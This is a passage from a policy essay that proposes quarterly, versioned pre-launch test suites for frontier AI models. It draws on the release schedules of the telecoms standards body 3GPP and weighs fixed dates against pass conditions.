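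A model can be much more capable than its predecessor even if it comes out soon after. METR, for example, considered Mythos 5.2 a substantial advance on Fable 5.1 at tasks whose results a computer can check. But a cycle of two or three months at least matches the pace at which developers already produce models. Heron's testing and first two stages might take about two months, so the developer would be training the next model while the public was starting to use Heron. 3GPP overlaps its releases in the same way.

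Short cycles also make the tests affordable. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars. METR would need 86,400 hours, or about 43 years of one person's work, to test a model with an 864-hour horizon in the same way. After 75 days, the trend gives a horizon of about 43 hours, and the same exercise would take 4,300 hours, which is expensive but affordable for an industry that spends billions on training.

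### Fixed dates or conditions

Fixed dates let other people plan. A laboratory can hire staff for a known test period, and a hospital can arrange to try a new model before relying on it. 3GPP's calendar lets chip designers start work years before the final freeze. But a fixed launch date also puts pressure on anyone who might object. A tester who finds a serious fault in the last week has to argue against a launch that the company has already announced and customers are waiting for.

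3GPP doesn't always keep to its dates. During the pandemic it replaced physical meetings with electronic ones, and in the busiest groups traffic peaked at more than 1,000 emails a day. According to *Release 17 timeline agreed*, 3GPP moved the protocol freeze to March 2022 and left the content unchanged, although its rules would normally push late features into the next release. Members then held back full work on Release 18 until Release 17 had reached its functional freeze, according to 3GPP's *Rel-17 a Priority as F2F time proves elusive*.

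Organisations can also meet a deadline by postponing some of the work due on it. IEEE ComSoc's *3GPP approves timelines for Release 21* quotes an analysis that describes the 6G package due for approval in March 2027 as a placeholder. Three of the radio working groups will settle their parts of it three months later. This delay does little harm in a planning document, but an AI developer that launched on time and finished its tests three months later would defeat the purpose of the gate.

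A gate based on conditions avoids this pressure, but people can disagree about whether a model has met them. In early November Anthropic was saying that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically accelerated AI research. After reading METR's report, Cotra concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the company had already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but had not worked on the report or seen the unredacted version. For a gate to work, someone other than the developer needs the authority to settle such disagreements.

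It is probably best to hold the tests on fixed dates but make launch depend on the results. Testers could publish a new suite every quarter and reserve a period for examining models. The developer would know when to submit Heron, but could launch it only if it passed. If Heron failed, the developer could resubmit it the next quarter. A three-month delay would still hurt the developer, because the time horizons of rivals' models might grow by a factor of 1.8 in that time, so testers should also offer earlier retests for small, well-defined faults.

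### Changing the tests without changing the rules

A standard can stay stable even if its tests change every quarter, and 3GPP already works this way. Genoud describes how its Task Force 160 maintains more than 30 suites of phone tests and publishes new code every two or three months. The procedure for checking and accepting each test stays much the same.

METR has begun to version its tests too. Most of the tasks behind its original time horizons took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), so METR added longer tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 and removed some flawed ones. The new version also gave a much higher estimate of the rate of AI progress. A developer or regulator who compared an old model's score on version 1.0 with a new model's score on version 1.1 could therefore mistake a change in the test for a change in the models.

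Heron's testers should also run the previous model on every new suite. They should announce the suite's version before the developer freezes Heron, so that neither side can choose the tests after seeing the results. The rules for adding a task could stay the same for years. They would cover who may propose it, how to show that it is possible, how testers check the scoring, and when it starts to count. If someone discovers a serious danger between versions, the testers can add an emergency test, as 3GPP can approve an exceptional change to a frozen specification by consensus.
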